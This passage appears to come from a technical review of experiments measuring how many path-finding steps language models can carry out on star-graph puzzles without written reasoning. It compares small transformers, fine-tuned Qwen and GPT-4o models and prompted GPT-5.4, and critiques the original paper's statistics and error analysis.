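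The amount of data is a more serious gap. In *Beyond A* (2024), transformers learned to solve mazes from solutions alone or from solutions preceded by a written record of the search. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, the solution-only models got much worse, while the models also trained on search records declined less. The solution-only models needed a much larger training set to match even the weakest of the others. The solution-only models wrote out whole routes, so the experiment doesn't test latent depth, but it suggests that 100,000 examples may be few for learning to search from answers alone.

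*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* uses a star-graph task that is closer to the puzzle. Ordinary next-token transformers learned this task with perfect accuracy from up to 50 million distinct examples. Xu and colleagues' models also processed up to 50 million puzzles, but these were the same 100,000 repeated 500 times, so the models could have memorised them.

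More data alone wasn't enough. The successful models had a training objective that made them model the graph's structure as well as use it, and models with the baseline objective failed to converge. So the limit of three probably depends more on the training signal than on the number of puzzles. Saparov and colleagues' small transformers learned deep searches when trained on mixed depths, which also suggests that training is the cause.

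### Learning a graph from training examples

The star graph is only one kind of path problem, and model size may matter more on others. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) varied model size on a task where the graph never appears in the prompt. The model is given two nodes and outputs yes or no, depending on whether a path leads from the first to the second. It has to learn the graph from many such pairs, much as a language model learns from separate documents that A causes B and that B causes C.

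Their transformers had four layers and an embedding width (the length of the vector that stands for each node) of 32 to 1,024. Each experiment used ten random seeds. The model hadn't seen the test pairs in training.

Larger models did better on one type of graph, the grid, where every node has coordinates and edges lead only towards higher ones. With 100 nodes in a 10 × 10 grid, node (2, 3) can reach (5, 7), because neither coordinate decreases, but it can't reach (6, 1). As the embedding grew wider, test loss fell and test accuracy approached 100%. This isn't evidence of greater latent depth. Although the longest path in the grid has 18 edges, a model that has learned the coordinates only has to compare two pairs of numbers and doesn't have to follow any edges.

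Greater width didn't help on the other type, in which the 100 nodes formed ten separate chains of ten. The models fitted their training pairs almost perfectly, but test accuracy didn't improve with size, and test loss rose. With 15 or 20 chains, the largest model did no better either. Increasing the width from 256 to 1,024 helped little on grids with more dimensions, which were harder to learn.

Increasing the graph size improved test accuracy much more than increasing the model size. With ten chains and a width of 256, accuracy was about 60% on graphs of 50 nodes, about 80% on 100, and close to 100% on 200 or more. Larger graphs contain longer paths, but they also supply more training data. Ten chains of 40 nodes contain 7,800 connected pairs, compared with 450 for ten chains of ten nodes.

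Chains, like grids, have a simple low-dimensional embedding from which a model can read off connectivity, although Roy and Saparov suggest that chains are hard because they lack one. One coordinate per node is too few, but two are enough. For example, the chains A → B → C and D → E → F can be embedded by placing A, B and C at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and D, E and F at (3, −3), (4, −2) and (5, −1). A path then exists from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases, which is the same rule as for the grid, and further chains can continue the pattern. The models had difficulty learning this solution from short chains, where each node is connected to only a few others, and extra width didn't make up for the missing examples.

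That agrees with the star-graph results, where greater width didn't help either. But Roy and Saparov kept every model at four layers, so their experiment didn't test whether more layers would help.

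## Fine-tuning large models and testing them beyond their training depth

Fine-tuning large pretrained models raises the discovery limit from three steps to at most five. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned five such models on star graphs and then tested them on deeper ones. The best of them still beat chance at depth eight, well past the depth where direct training stopped working.

### The training runs

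Four of the models are Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 8 and 32 billion. The researchers used the base versions, which have had pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The fifth model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned through the company's programming interface.

The prompt explains in words that the graph is a list of edges, each written as two numbers, then gives the edges, the source and the target. The model must name the first node after the source on the shortest path to the target. The prompt ends with the instruction "Return an integer only", and the test prompts use the same wording.

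As with the small transformer, each run starts from a fresh copy of the model and uses graphs of a single depth and branch factor. The amount of training differs a great deal between models, which complicates comparisons between them:

| Model | Training graphs | Passes over them | Updates (approx.) | Test graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B, Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 1 | 310 | 2,048 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 1 | 250 | 2,048 |
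| GPT-4o | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

(The update counts follow from batch sizes of 32, 8 and 1.)

The Qwen models were trained on each graph only once, so they couldn't memorise graphs as the small transformer did during its 500 passes through the training data. When a Qwen run fails, the model learns to guess among the start node's neighbours and then stops improving.

Anyone repeating this experiment should first calculate the token accuracy at which guessing plateaus, because the paper's training curves count the end marker as well as the answer. If the answer is one token, a model that guesses among k neighbours and always gets the end marker right has a token accuracy of (1/k + 1)/2, which is 75% with two branches and 55% with ten. With two branches, a curve that levels off at 75% may look like partial success even though the model can't follow a path at all.

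### Discovery limits from three to five

At m = 3, all five models solved the puzzle with every branch factor, and the lowest skill was 0.97. These are the scores at greater depths:

| Model | Depth | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | m = 4 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | m = 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | m = 5 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
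| Qwen 3-8B | m = 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 3-8B | m = 5 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3-32B | m = 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3-32B | m = 5 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3-32B | m = 6 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | m = 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | m = 5 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
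| GPT-4o | m = 6 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.05 | −0.06 |

The discovery limit is therefore three for Qwen 2.5-7B, four for Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B, and five for Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o.

Of the 80 runs, including those at m = 3, 50 ended with a skill of 0.96 or more and the other 30 with 0.08 or less, so the lenient pass rule made no difference here. There is also no sign that GPT-4o had a weak ability at m = 6 that its test set was too small to detect. Its five scores there add up to 132 right answers out of 500, and guessing would give about 138.

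The failures are oddly scattered across branch counts. If the number of branches determined difficulty, they would cluster at one end of the range. Qwen 3-32B at m = 5 solved graphs with four and five branches but scored at chance with two, three and ten. GPT-4o failed only with four branches, which Qwen 3-32B solved. Qwen 3-8B at m = 4 failed only with two, the smallest of the five graphs.

Two-branch graphs may be harder to learn than they look. A model that guesses among k neighbours has a loss of ln k on the answer, which is 0.69 with two branches and 2.30 with ten, so finding the path reduces the loss less when there are only two. This could explain why both Qwen 3 models had trouble with two branches, but not why GPT-4o failed with four or why Qwen 3-32B failed with ten.

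Chance in training is a more likely explanation for most of the scatter. Every copy of a pretrained model starts from the same weights, but the training graphs and their order vary, and the model may or may not learn the strategy within a few hundred updates. Xu and colleagues report one score for each setting, with no repeated seeds, so the effect of chance is unknown and could be large. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained small transformers on a related graph task, and the version that had to answer directly varied more between seeds than versions with extra computation steps.

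Without repeated runs, the best available way to judge how firm the limits are is to treat the five branch factors as five attempts at the same depth, though this is only roughly right. A model that succeeded in 45% of its runs at some depth would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time, so five failures are weak evidence that a model can't learn a depth at all.

The differences between models vary in strength too. At m = 4, Qwen 2.5-32B succeeded in all five runs and Qwen 2.5-7B in none. If both had the same chance of success, luck would split the results that way only once in 252 times. At m = 5, Qwen 3-32B succeeded twice and Qwen 2.5-32B never. With two successes among ten runs, both would land on Qwen 3-32B 22% of the time by luck alone, so the gap between a limit of four and a limit of five for these two models may not be real. (GPT-4o's four successes at that depth are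 harder to put down to luck, at about 2%.)

The easiest way to improve the experiment would be to do more runs at the first failing depth. If a model failed in all 20 runs at m = 6, its success rate there would probably be below 14%.

Longer training runs would also help. Xu and colleagues argue that the sharp drop from perfect scores to guessing makes it unlikely that more data alone would raise the limit. But accuracy in these runs also jumps suddenly after a plateau at the guessing level. A run that ends just before the jump scores the same as one that would never improve, so the sharp drop doesn't show whether a failed run ended too early or would never have succeeded.

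### Why breadth comes more easily than depth

The fine-tuned models' clearest advantage over the small transformers is that they can handle more branches. All five fine-tuned models solved ten-branch graphs at m = 3, while none of the eight versions of the small transformer did. Qwen 2.5-7B has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the default small transformer, but it could handle only more branches, not deeper ones. Likewise, GPT-4o learned to find the right node in a 51-node graph with ten branches of depth five, but not in a 13-node graph with two branches of depth six.

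For a model that traces back from the target, extra branches make each lookup harder but, unlike extra depth, don't add lookups. Going from two branches to ten at m = 5 lengthens the edge list from 10 pairs to 50, but the model still needs only four lookups. Attention compares a query with the whole list at once, so the model only has to be more precise in picking out the one matching label.

Going from m = 5 to m = 6 adds a fifth lookup that depends on the result of the other four. Training on final answers rewards the model only when all five lookups work together. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models' failures all occurred in the second stage of learning, after the model had learned to name a neighbour of the start.

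The paper describes the gain in breadth as an effect of scale, but pretraining probably contributed more than size did, since increasing the small transformer's parameters sixteenfold did not improve its performance on ten-branch graphs. Ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice at finding an earlier mention of a name and reading what is next to it, which is most of what the first stage requires. Qwen 3-8B already had a skill of 0.14 on ten-branch graphs of depth three before any fine-tuning.

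The evidence that breadth grows faster than depth also comes almost entirely from comparing models with and without pretraining. All five pretrained models solved ten branches at m = 3, the highest number tested, so the test could not show any differences in breadth between them at that depth. Their depth limits did differ, with the larger Qwen 2.5 model reaching a depth of four and the smaller one three.

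Pretraining also changes what counts as discovery. Training at a single depth keeps a model from building on shallower training problems, but a pretrained model may already know how to solve shallower problems. GPT-4o passed at m = 3 and m = 4 without fine-tuning or solved examples, so the 100 training graphs at m = 4 must have strengthened an ability it already had. Qwen 3-8B came closer to discovery. At m = 4, it did no better than guessing before fine-tuning and was nearly perfect afterwards with four of the five branch factors. But it could already solve some graphs at m = 3, so it had an existing ability to build on.

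### Testing models deeper than they trained

To measure the execution limit, Xu and colleagues tested one fine-tuned copy of each model, with no further training, at every depth from three to ten. They chose the copy trained on the deepest graphs that the model had solved almost perfectly, with the largest number of branches at that depth. For Qwen 3-32B, this was the copy trained on five branches of depth five. At each test depth, they averaged skill over the five branch factors.

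| Model | Trained at depth | Above chance up to depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 4 | at least 5 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 4 | at least 5 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 8 or 9 |

The paper is inconsistent about the depth GPT-4o reached. The abstract gives eight as the greatest depth for any model, but in the main text GPT-4o stays above chance up to four steps past its training depth of five, which is a depth of nine. The two figures may rest on different criteria, such as an average just above zero for one and a statistically significant score for the other. Eight is the safer figure because GPT-4o reached it on either reading and Qwen 3-32B reached it too.

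Copies of Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o trained directly on six-step graphs (m = 6) scored no better than chance. Copies trained on five-step graphs, with no six-step examples, beat chance on the same six-step test. For each model, the architecture, starting weights and number of training graphs were the same under both kinds of training, so insufficient network capacity can't explain why direct training failed at six steps.

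The paper states that direct training also fails at seven and eight steps, but its tables give scores for direct training only up to m = 6, where the procedure for finding the discovery limit would have stopped. The missing scores matter little, because direct training is unlikely to fail at six steps and succeed at eight.

The four models trained at depth four or five also did almost perfectly on shallower graphs. A model trained only at m = 5 could get every training graph right by making exactly four lookups back from the target. On a graph of depth three, however, that routine would reach the answer on the second lookup, the start on the third, and an unrelated node on the fourth. So the models must either have had a way of stopping at the start's neighbour or have used a separate procedure for shallow graphs left over from pretraining.

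Reaching depth eight doesn't necessarily take three more serial steps than reaching depth five. With repeated doubling, three rounds are enough for any depth from five to eight, so a model that learned this method at m = 5 would also solve depths six to eight but fail at nine. However, pure doubling would give perfect scores up to depth eight, whereas skill declined as the graphs got deeper.

A mixed strategy could produce the decline. If a causal model can join two edges early only when they come in a favourable order, the share of graphs it can solve in a fixed number of rounds would shrink gradually with depth. An experimenter could check this by grouping the seven- and eight-step test graphs by the order of the edges on the correct branch and comparing accuracy. Large differences would suggest that the model joins edges as it reads. No difference would make it more likely that the model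 follows one edge at a time.

Models trained to answer directly don't always generalise to greater depths. Cheng and Zhang trained four-layer transformers from random weights on sentences of the form "A is B", each standing for a one-way link. The model had to decide which of two candidates could be reached from a given node. They trained the models on chains of three to six links and tested them on chains of seven to twelve. The direct-answer model did clearly worse on the longer chains than models that fed their internal state back in for several extra steps.

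The researchers then checked whether the direct-answer model was using a shortcut. They redirected one or two links that weren't on the correct path, which changed how many links pointed at each candidate without changing the right answer. The model's accuracy changed substantially. In its training graphs, the correct candidate had tended to have fewer incoming links, and the model had learned to rely on that.

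A star graph offers no such clue, since every branch ends in a node with one edge. Without a shortcut, a model could score well at the training depth only by connecting edges, which may partly explain why the fine-tuned models could extend what they had learned. But those models were also far larger and had been pretrained, so the two experiments can't show how much the lack of a shortcut mattered.

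### Where the wrong answers fall

Several models scored well below zero on the deepest graphs, so they must have been making a systematic mistake. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the wrong answers by position in the graph.

Take the earlier example, in which the start is node 5, the target is node 1 and the correct branch is 5 – 4 – 8 – 1. The right answer is 4. The other branches are 5 – 9 – 2 – 7 and 5 – 3 – 10 – 6. A wrong answer can be one of three kinds:

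- A **neighbour error** is a node next to the start on the wrong branch, here 9 or 3.
- An **on-path error** is a node further along the correct branch, here 8 or 1.
- An **off-path error** is any other node, here 2, 7, 10, 6 or the start itself.

The formal definitions use d₁, the distance from the answer to the start, and d₂, the distance from the answer to the target. Neighbour errors have d₁ = 1. The paper defines on-path errors by d₂ < k − 1 and off-path errors by d₂ ≥ k. These conditions can't be right, because k is the number of branches. On a graph with ten branches of depth five, the start is five edges from the target, so it would meet the printed condition for an on-path error. With two branches, a node on the correct branch two edges from the target would meet the condition for an off-path error.

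Replacing k with m fixes the problem. Nodes on the correct branch beyond the first are at most m − 2 edges from the target, the start is m edges away, and nodes on wrong branches are further away. The only node left out, at distance m − 1 on the correct branch, is the right answer. This also matches the paper's verbal descriptions, so k is probably a mistake in the write-up. If the same mistake was in the analysis code, the reported shares would be wrong, and graphs with many branches would show far too many on-path errors.

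According to the reported figures, 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors were on-path. On a graph with k branches of depth m, a model that picked wrong nodes at random would make (m − 1)/(km) of its errors on-path, or 15% with five branches of depth four. A substantial share of the other fine-tuned models' errors were also on-path. Copies trained one step past the discovery limit, which never got beyond guessing, did not show this pattern.

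Xu and colleagues conclude that the models find the correct branch but can't complete all the steps, which gives the models too much credit for finding the branch. The target is on the correct branch, so a model that traces back from it stays on that branch until it reaches the start. Even copying the target, which takes no lookups, counts as an on-path error. The errors are good evidence that the model works backwards from the target, since a failed search from the start would more naturally end on a neighbour, but they don't show that the model has connected the target to the start.

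The second half depends on why the trace stops. Qwen 2.5-7B was trained only at m = 3, where two lookups are always enough, so it did not need to learn anything more flexible. If each branch in the example gains a node, the correct one becomes 5 – 4 – 8 – 1 – 11 and the target is 11. Two lookups back from 11 lead to 1 and then to 8, which is an on-path error. A model that had simply learned to make two lookups would make this error on every graph of depth four, even if its layers could perform ten.

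A limit on the network would produce the same kind of error, because a model that runs out of layers before it reaches the start also ends up partway along the branch. The three categories can't separate these explanations, but the distance from the wrong answer to the target could. Wrong answers that always lie two edges from the target, however deep the graph, would point to a fixed number of lookups. A model that runs out of layers should get as far back as its layers allow, which could be more than two edges.

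A fixed routine is less plausible for Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o because they solved some graphs several steps deeper than their training graphs. Their on-path shares were also lower. The researchers found that this share falls as models become more capable, and they suggest that larger models learn several strategies while smaller ones stick to one. A simpler possibility is that the larger models have learned that the answer must be next to the start. When their trace doesn't reach the answer, they may guess among the start's neighbours, which would replace an on-path error with a neighbour error or, occasionally, a correct answer by chance.

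On-path errors also make skill a misleading measure of the depth a model can reach. A model that makes these errors stops partway along the branch instead of guessing a neighbour, so its right answers aren't luck. Skill still treats 1/k of the answers as luck, because it assumes that a model that can't find the answer guesses a neighbour. Suppose a model solves 30% of the graphs at some depth and makes on-path errors on the rest. Its skill is −0.40 with two branches, −0.05 with three, 0.07 with four, 0.13 with five and 0.22 with ten. The average is almost zero, the same as for a model that only guesses.

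The averaged scores could therefore understate the execution limit, especially for a model like Qwen 2.5-7B, whose errors are nearly all on-path. Reporting plain accuracy alongside the share of each type of error would avoid this.

The measured limit of eight steps applies to a strategy that a model learned at depth five, and it may be a poor guide to what the network could do after different training. The small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on mixed depths carried out at least 15 steps in one forward pass. A model trained only on five-step graphs gets no training signal to keep its intermediate results accurate over a longer trace or to fit more lookups into its layers, so its accuracy may fade after eight steps, long before it reaches the network's capacity.

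## Prompting frontier models with written reasoning turned off

OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues could only prompt it. With three solved examples in the prompt, the model beat chance on star graphs up to depth seven, two steps past the discovery limit of any model they fine-tuned. How far to trust that number depends on whether the model really wrote nothing before answering and on how the pass rule treats weak abilities.

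### Switching written reasoning off

GPT-5.4 normally writes a hidden reasoning trace before its visible answer. A setting called reasoning effort controls the length of this trace, and Xu and colleagues set it to "none".

That setting doesn't stop a model from writing its steps in the visible answer, so the prompt has to forbid it. The wording used for fine-tuning was too weak, because models without task training often added explanations in preliminary tests. The stricter version has a system message that bans explanations and intermediate reasoning, and a user message that repeats the ban and asks for the node inside a pair of answer tags. The few-shot prompt adds three solved puzzles with the same depth and branch factor as the test puzzle, showing only the answer and not the path.

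Qwen 2.5-7B kept writing out its reasoning anyway, with and without examples, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the prompting tests. This was right, because a correct answer after written steps is not evidence of latent depth. Anyone with a model's weights can also supply the opening tag and check which node label the model scores highest as the next token. This guarantees an immediate answer, but it may understate the ability of a model that would have written something else at that point.

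With a closed model, the experimenter should check every response for written steps and for hidden reasoning tokens, which the service counts. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, checked 540 responses from each of two OpenAI models and found neither. Subramani told the models to give the final answer on the first token, a blunter instruction than Xu and colleagues used. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* set reasoning effort to "low" rather than "none", and the service still reported zero hidden reasoning tokens on all 71,000 samples. The count is therefore better evidence than the setting, but Xu and colleagues report the setting without any counts.

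Some models don't let users turn written reasoning off. According to *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, GPT-5 was the only such OpenAI model in its tests, and the experimenter planned to discard any answer that used reasoning tokens. For Google's Gemini models, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* put 20 solved examples in the prompt, which greatly reduced how often the models wrote out reasoning but didn't stop it completely. Discarding the remaining cases can overstate a model's latent reasoning depth if it writes out reasoning mostly on hard puzzles, while marking them wrong can understate it, so a careful test would report how many there were.

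The scores also suggest that GPT-5.4 was not writing out its steps somewhere, since it was at chance on graphs of depth eight when given no examples. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on a related branching task with reasoning left on, and attributes this to written reasoning that deals with one branch at a time.

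### Computation on the prompt's own tokens

A model that writes no reasoning can still use the positions of the prompt's tokens to join edges or store partial results before it answers.

Adding meaningless filler tokens to a prompt can make a real difference to scores. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that adding 500 counting tokens ("1, 2, 3" and so on) to the end of the prompt raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points from a baseline of 77.1%. But ten such tokens lowered the score on another benchmark by about 14 points. Redwood Research found that performance on two-step questions rose smoothly with more filler tokens, and that repeating the problem in the prompt also improved it.

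A longer prompt gives an ordinary transformer more room for parallel computation, but not serial computation, because the number of layers sets the serial depth, as Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* notes. It can still help the model use a strategy that needs fewer serial steps, such as repeated doubling.

The two prompts that Xu and colleagues used leave different amounts of room for computation after the puzzle. In the zero-shot prompt, the graph and target come first, and several sentences of instructions follow, which gives the model dozens of tokens for further computation. In the few-shot prompt, the instructions and examples come first and the test puzzle comes last. A causal model can't compute the answer at tokens that precede the puzzle, so the examples provide no extra room. Few-shot scores were nevertheless higher than zero-shot scores.

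The model also doesn't answer in quite the single forward pass that the paper describes, because it has to write the opening answer tag before the node, and the tag probably takes several tokens. The tag is the same for every puzzle, so it can't carry an intermediate result as written reasoning would. But it gives the model a few more positions to work with than a fine-tuned model gets when it returns only an integer.

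All this assumes an ordinary transformer, but outsiders can't check whether GPT-5.4 is one, and OpenAI hasn't published its number of layers. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a design in which the same layers run repeatedly and the early runs on one token can read what later runs computed for the previous token. In such a model, serial depth would grow with the length of the prompt. Nothing public shows that GPT-5.4 works this way, but without knowing its design and layer count, outsiders can't convert its score into a number of steps per layer. Providers can also block the test, as Anthropic's service did when the same experimenter sent arithmetic prompts to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and it rejected them as possible reverse engineering.

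### Scores at each depth

These are average skills over the five branch factors:

| Model | Solved examples | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 0 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 3 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

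The other two models did worse. With examples, Qwen 2.5-32B averaged 0.47 at m = 3 and 0.13 at m = 4, while Qwen 3-8B averaged 0.22 at m = 3 and fell to chance at m = 4.

Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 at depths seven and eight. Without examples, it averaged 0.09 at depth seven and −0.02 at depth eight, failing at both. With examples, it passed at seven and failed at eight. Its reported limit is therefore five without examples and seven with them, compared with four for GPT-4o in both cases.

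GPT-5.4 can now solve two-branch graphs of depth six, which are still unsolvable according to the paper. With examples, it gave 83 right answers out of 100, a skill of 0.66.

Prompted models' skill falls gradually as the path gets longer, whereas nearly every fine-tuning run ended in either near-perfect scores or guessing. A constant error rate per lookup doesn't explain the decline in GPT-5.4's skill. If each lookup succeeded with the same probability r, skill would be about r^(m − 1). GPT-5.4's zero-shot skill of 0.86 at m = 4 gives r = 0.95, which predicts 0.77 at m = 6. The actual figure was 0.19, so the lookups must become less reliable as the path gets longer. A model that runs out of layers on some puzzles but not others would show this pattern.

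Breadth matters more here than it did after fine-tuning. At m = 6 with examples, GPT-5.4's skill was between 0.61 and 0.76 with two to five branches but only 0.36 with ten. At m = 4 with examples, GPT-4o scored at least 0.46 with two to five branches but 0.07 with ten, below the 0.12 it scored without examples. The examples may contribute to these low scores. A prompt with three solved ten-branch puzzles of depth six contains 240 edges, including those in the test graph. Every graph uses the same small integers as labels, so most labels in the test graph also appear in the other three, and the model has to find the right label in the right graph at each lookup.

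### Pooling the near misses at depth six

Without examples, GPT-5.4 fails at m = 6 on each branch factor separately. But all five of its scores are above chance, and two are a single answer short of the threshold. These counts follow from the published skill scores and the binomial test described earlier:

| Branches | Right answers out of 100 | Expected from guessing | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
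| 2 | 55 | 50.0 | 72 |
| 3 | 47 | 33.3 | 55 |
| 4 | 42 | 25.0 | 46 |
| 5 | 38 | 20.0 | 39 |
| 10 | 25 | 10.0 | 26 |
| Total | 207 | 138.3 | |

Xu and colleagues don't combine the five tests, but together they show that GPT-5.4 did much better than guessing. The number of right answers from guessing on 100 puzzles with k branches has a variance of 100 × (1/k) × (1 − 1/k). For the five branch factors, that gives 25, 22.2, 18.75, 16 and 9, which add up to about 91, so the standard deviation of the total is about 9.5. GPT-5.4 got 207 right answers, which is 68.7 more than the 138.3 expected from guessing, or 7.2 standard deviations. The probability of doing this well by guessing is far below one in a billion, while the paper's threshold is one in 100,000.

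The objection that this test was chosen after seeing the scores would matter for a borderline result, but not for one this large. The test also favours the null hypothesis, because it assumes that the model always names a neighbour of the start. A model that sometimes names other nodes would get fewer answers right by luck.

GPT-5.4 can therefore solve some puzzles of depth six without examples, so its zero-shot limit should be six rather than five. At m = 7 its total was 167, which is 3.0 standard deviations above chance. This is suggestive but doesn't meet the paper's standard. At m = 8 its total was 134, slightly below chance.

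The correction leaves GPT-4o's limit at four, because its best total at m = 5, with examples, was 157, about two standard deviations above chance. The paper says that GPT-5.4 extends GPT-4o's zero-shot depth by one step, but with pooling the difference is two steps.

Pooling the results across branch factors could also change the few-shot limit of seven. A model one correct answer short of passing at every branch factor would have a total of 233 correct answers and an average skill of 0.28. So a reported failure at m = 8 could mean anything from pure guessing to solving more than a quarter of the puzzles. Anyone repeating the test should report the pooled total alongside the five separate results, or use 2,048 puzzles per setting, as Xu and colleagues did for the Qwen models.

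### What the solved examples contribute

For the Qwen base models, much of the gain from examples may arise because the examples clarify the request. Even on easy graphs of depth three, examples more than doubled Qwen 3-32B's average skill.

GPT-5.4 didn't have this problem. It reached a skill of 0.96 at m = 3 without examples, which shows that it could interpret the question and follow the answer format, both of which are the same at every depth. Yet at m = 6 the examples raised its skill from 0.19 to 0.63. Formatting could explain that gain only if harder puzzles made the model more likely to break the rules, for instance by starting to write an explanation.

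But three answers provide very little information for learning a new strategy. Each answer picks out one of k neighbours, so with ten branches it provides at most 3.3 bits, or about ten bits for all three. Final-answer training on thousands of puzzles often failed to produce a strategy, so GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have worked one out from three. More likely, it could already trace paths, and the examples made it do so more reliably.

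The examples could do this by showing what kind of graph to expect. The zero-shot prompt asks for the first node on the shortest path in an undirected graph and doesn't mention that the graph is a star or that all branches are equally long. From the examples, a model can learn that the target is always at the end of a branch and always the same number of edges from the start. It can then trace back a fixed number of steps without needing to check for junctions or compare alternative routes.

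Xu and colleagues did not run two simple controls that could separate these effects. The first would replace the answers in the examples with random neighbours of the start, which would keep the format and the shape of the graphs but remove the information about which branch is correct. If GPT-5.4 did as well with these as with correct answers, it would be using the examples only to learn what the task looks like. The second would use correct examples of a different depth. If GPT-5.4 did worse with these, that would suggest it uses the examples to set the number of steps.

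### Why seven is a lower bound

Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower bound on GPT-5.4's discovery limit because the other models got at least as deep with fine-tuning as with prompting. Under the study's pass rule, Qwen 2.5-32B reached depth four with both methods. Fine-tuning raised Qwen 3-8B from three to four, and Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o from four to five.

Fine-tuning should do at least as well, because it can strengthen a strategy that a model already has. At m = 4, it raised GPT-4o's average skill from 0.22 without examples to 0.99. Fine-tuning GPT-5.4 at m = 7 should therefore work too. If GPT-5.4 gained no more from fine-tuning than the other four models did, its limit would be seven or eight, although four models are a weak basis for a forecast.

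Prompting can also fail to elicit most of the ability a model shows after fine-tuning. On two-branch graphs of depth three, Qwen 3-8B had a skill of 0.04 when prompted with examples and 1.00 after fine-tuning.

GPT-5.4's few-shot result is a lower bound on its latent reasoning depth, so it can't establish a ceiling. Xu and colleagues write that the model "reaches only seven latent steps" and take this as a sign that scale alone doesn't help much. They defend this reading by pointing out that few-shot results closely tracked fine-tuned ones in the other models. That makes seven a reasonable estimate, but the experiment doesn't show how much deeper GPT-5.4 could go with training.

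The result also does not show that GPT-5.4 discovered its strategy from final answers alone. Its training data are secret and may include path-finding problems of many depths, possibly with worked solutions. Random labels stop a model from recalling the answers to particular puzzles, but it could still have learned the method in training. If GPT-5.4 was trained on a mixture of depths, its score of seven is closer to an execution limit than to the discovery limits of the fine-tuned models.

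### Models released after GPT-5.4

No one appears to have published star-graph results for any model released after GPT-5.4. The closest available test is a lookup task from a suite used in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff). The suite measures how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the lookup task and GPT-6 Astra 100%, on 1,000 questions with chains of up to ten lookups.

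Ten lookups would be enough to trace back a branch of depth eleven. But a lookup question specifies where to begin and what to look up next, while in a star-graph puzzle the model has to work out that it should start from the target. A chain of ten can also take as few as four rounds if the model joins links in parallel. So the result can't be converted into a planning depth, but it casts doubt on whether seven is still the deepest a frontier model can plan. Astra's perfect score also means the task was too easy to find Astra's limit.

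Testing Astra on star graphs would take only 500 short prompts per depth and wouldn't require access to the weights. The test should start at m = 7, to allow comparison with GPT-5.4, and continue until the pooled score falls to chance.

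## How much of the gain in depth comes from scale

Larger models do reach greater depths on star graphs, but Xu and colleagues' results don't show how much of the gain comes from their size. Model size, training method, amount of training and pretraining all change together:

| Model | Parameters | Regime | Training graphs | Test graphs | Depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 1.6 million | From scratch | 100,000 | 2,048 | 3 |
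| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | Fine-tuned | 10,000 | 2,048 | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 8 billion | Fine-tuned | 10,000 | 2,048 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 32 billion | Fine-tuned | 2,000 | 2,048 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 32 billion | Fine-tuned | 2,000 | 2,048 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Fine-tuned | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 8 billion | Few-shot | None | 2,048 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 32 billion | Few-shot | None | 2,048 | 4 |
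| Qwen 3-32B | 32 billion | Few-shot | None | 2,048 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Few-shot | None | 100 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | Few-shot | None | 100 | 7 |

Qwen 3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but reaches only two steps deeper, an average of one extra step per 140-fold increase in size. But Qwen 2.5-32B reaches one step deeper than Qwen 2.5-7B with only 4.6 times as many parameters.

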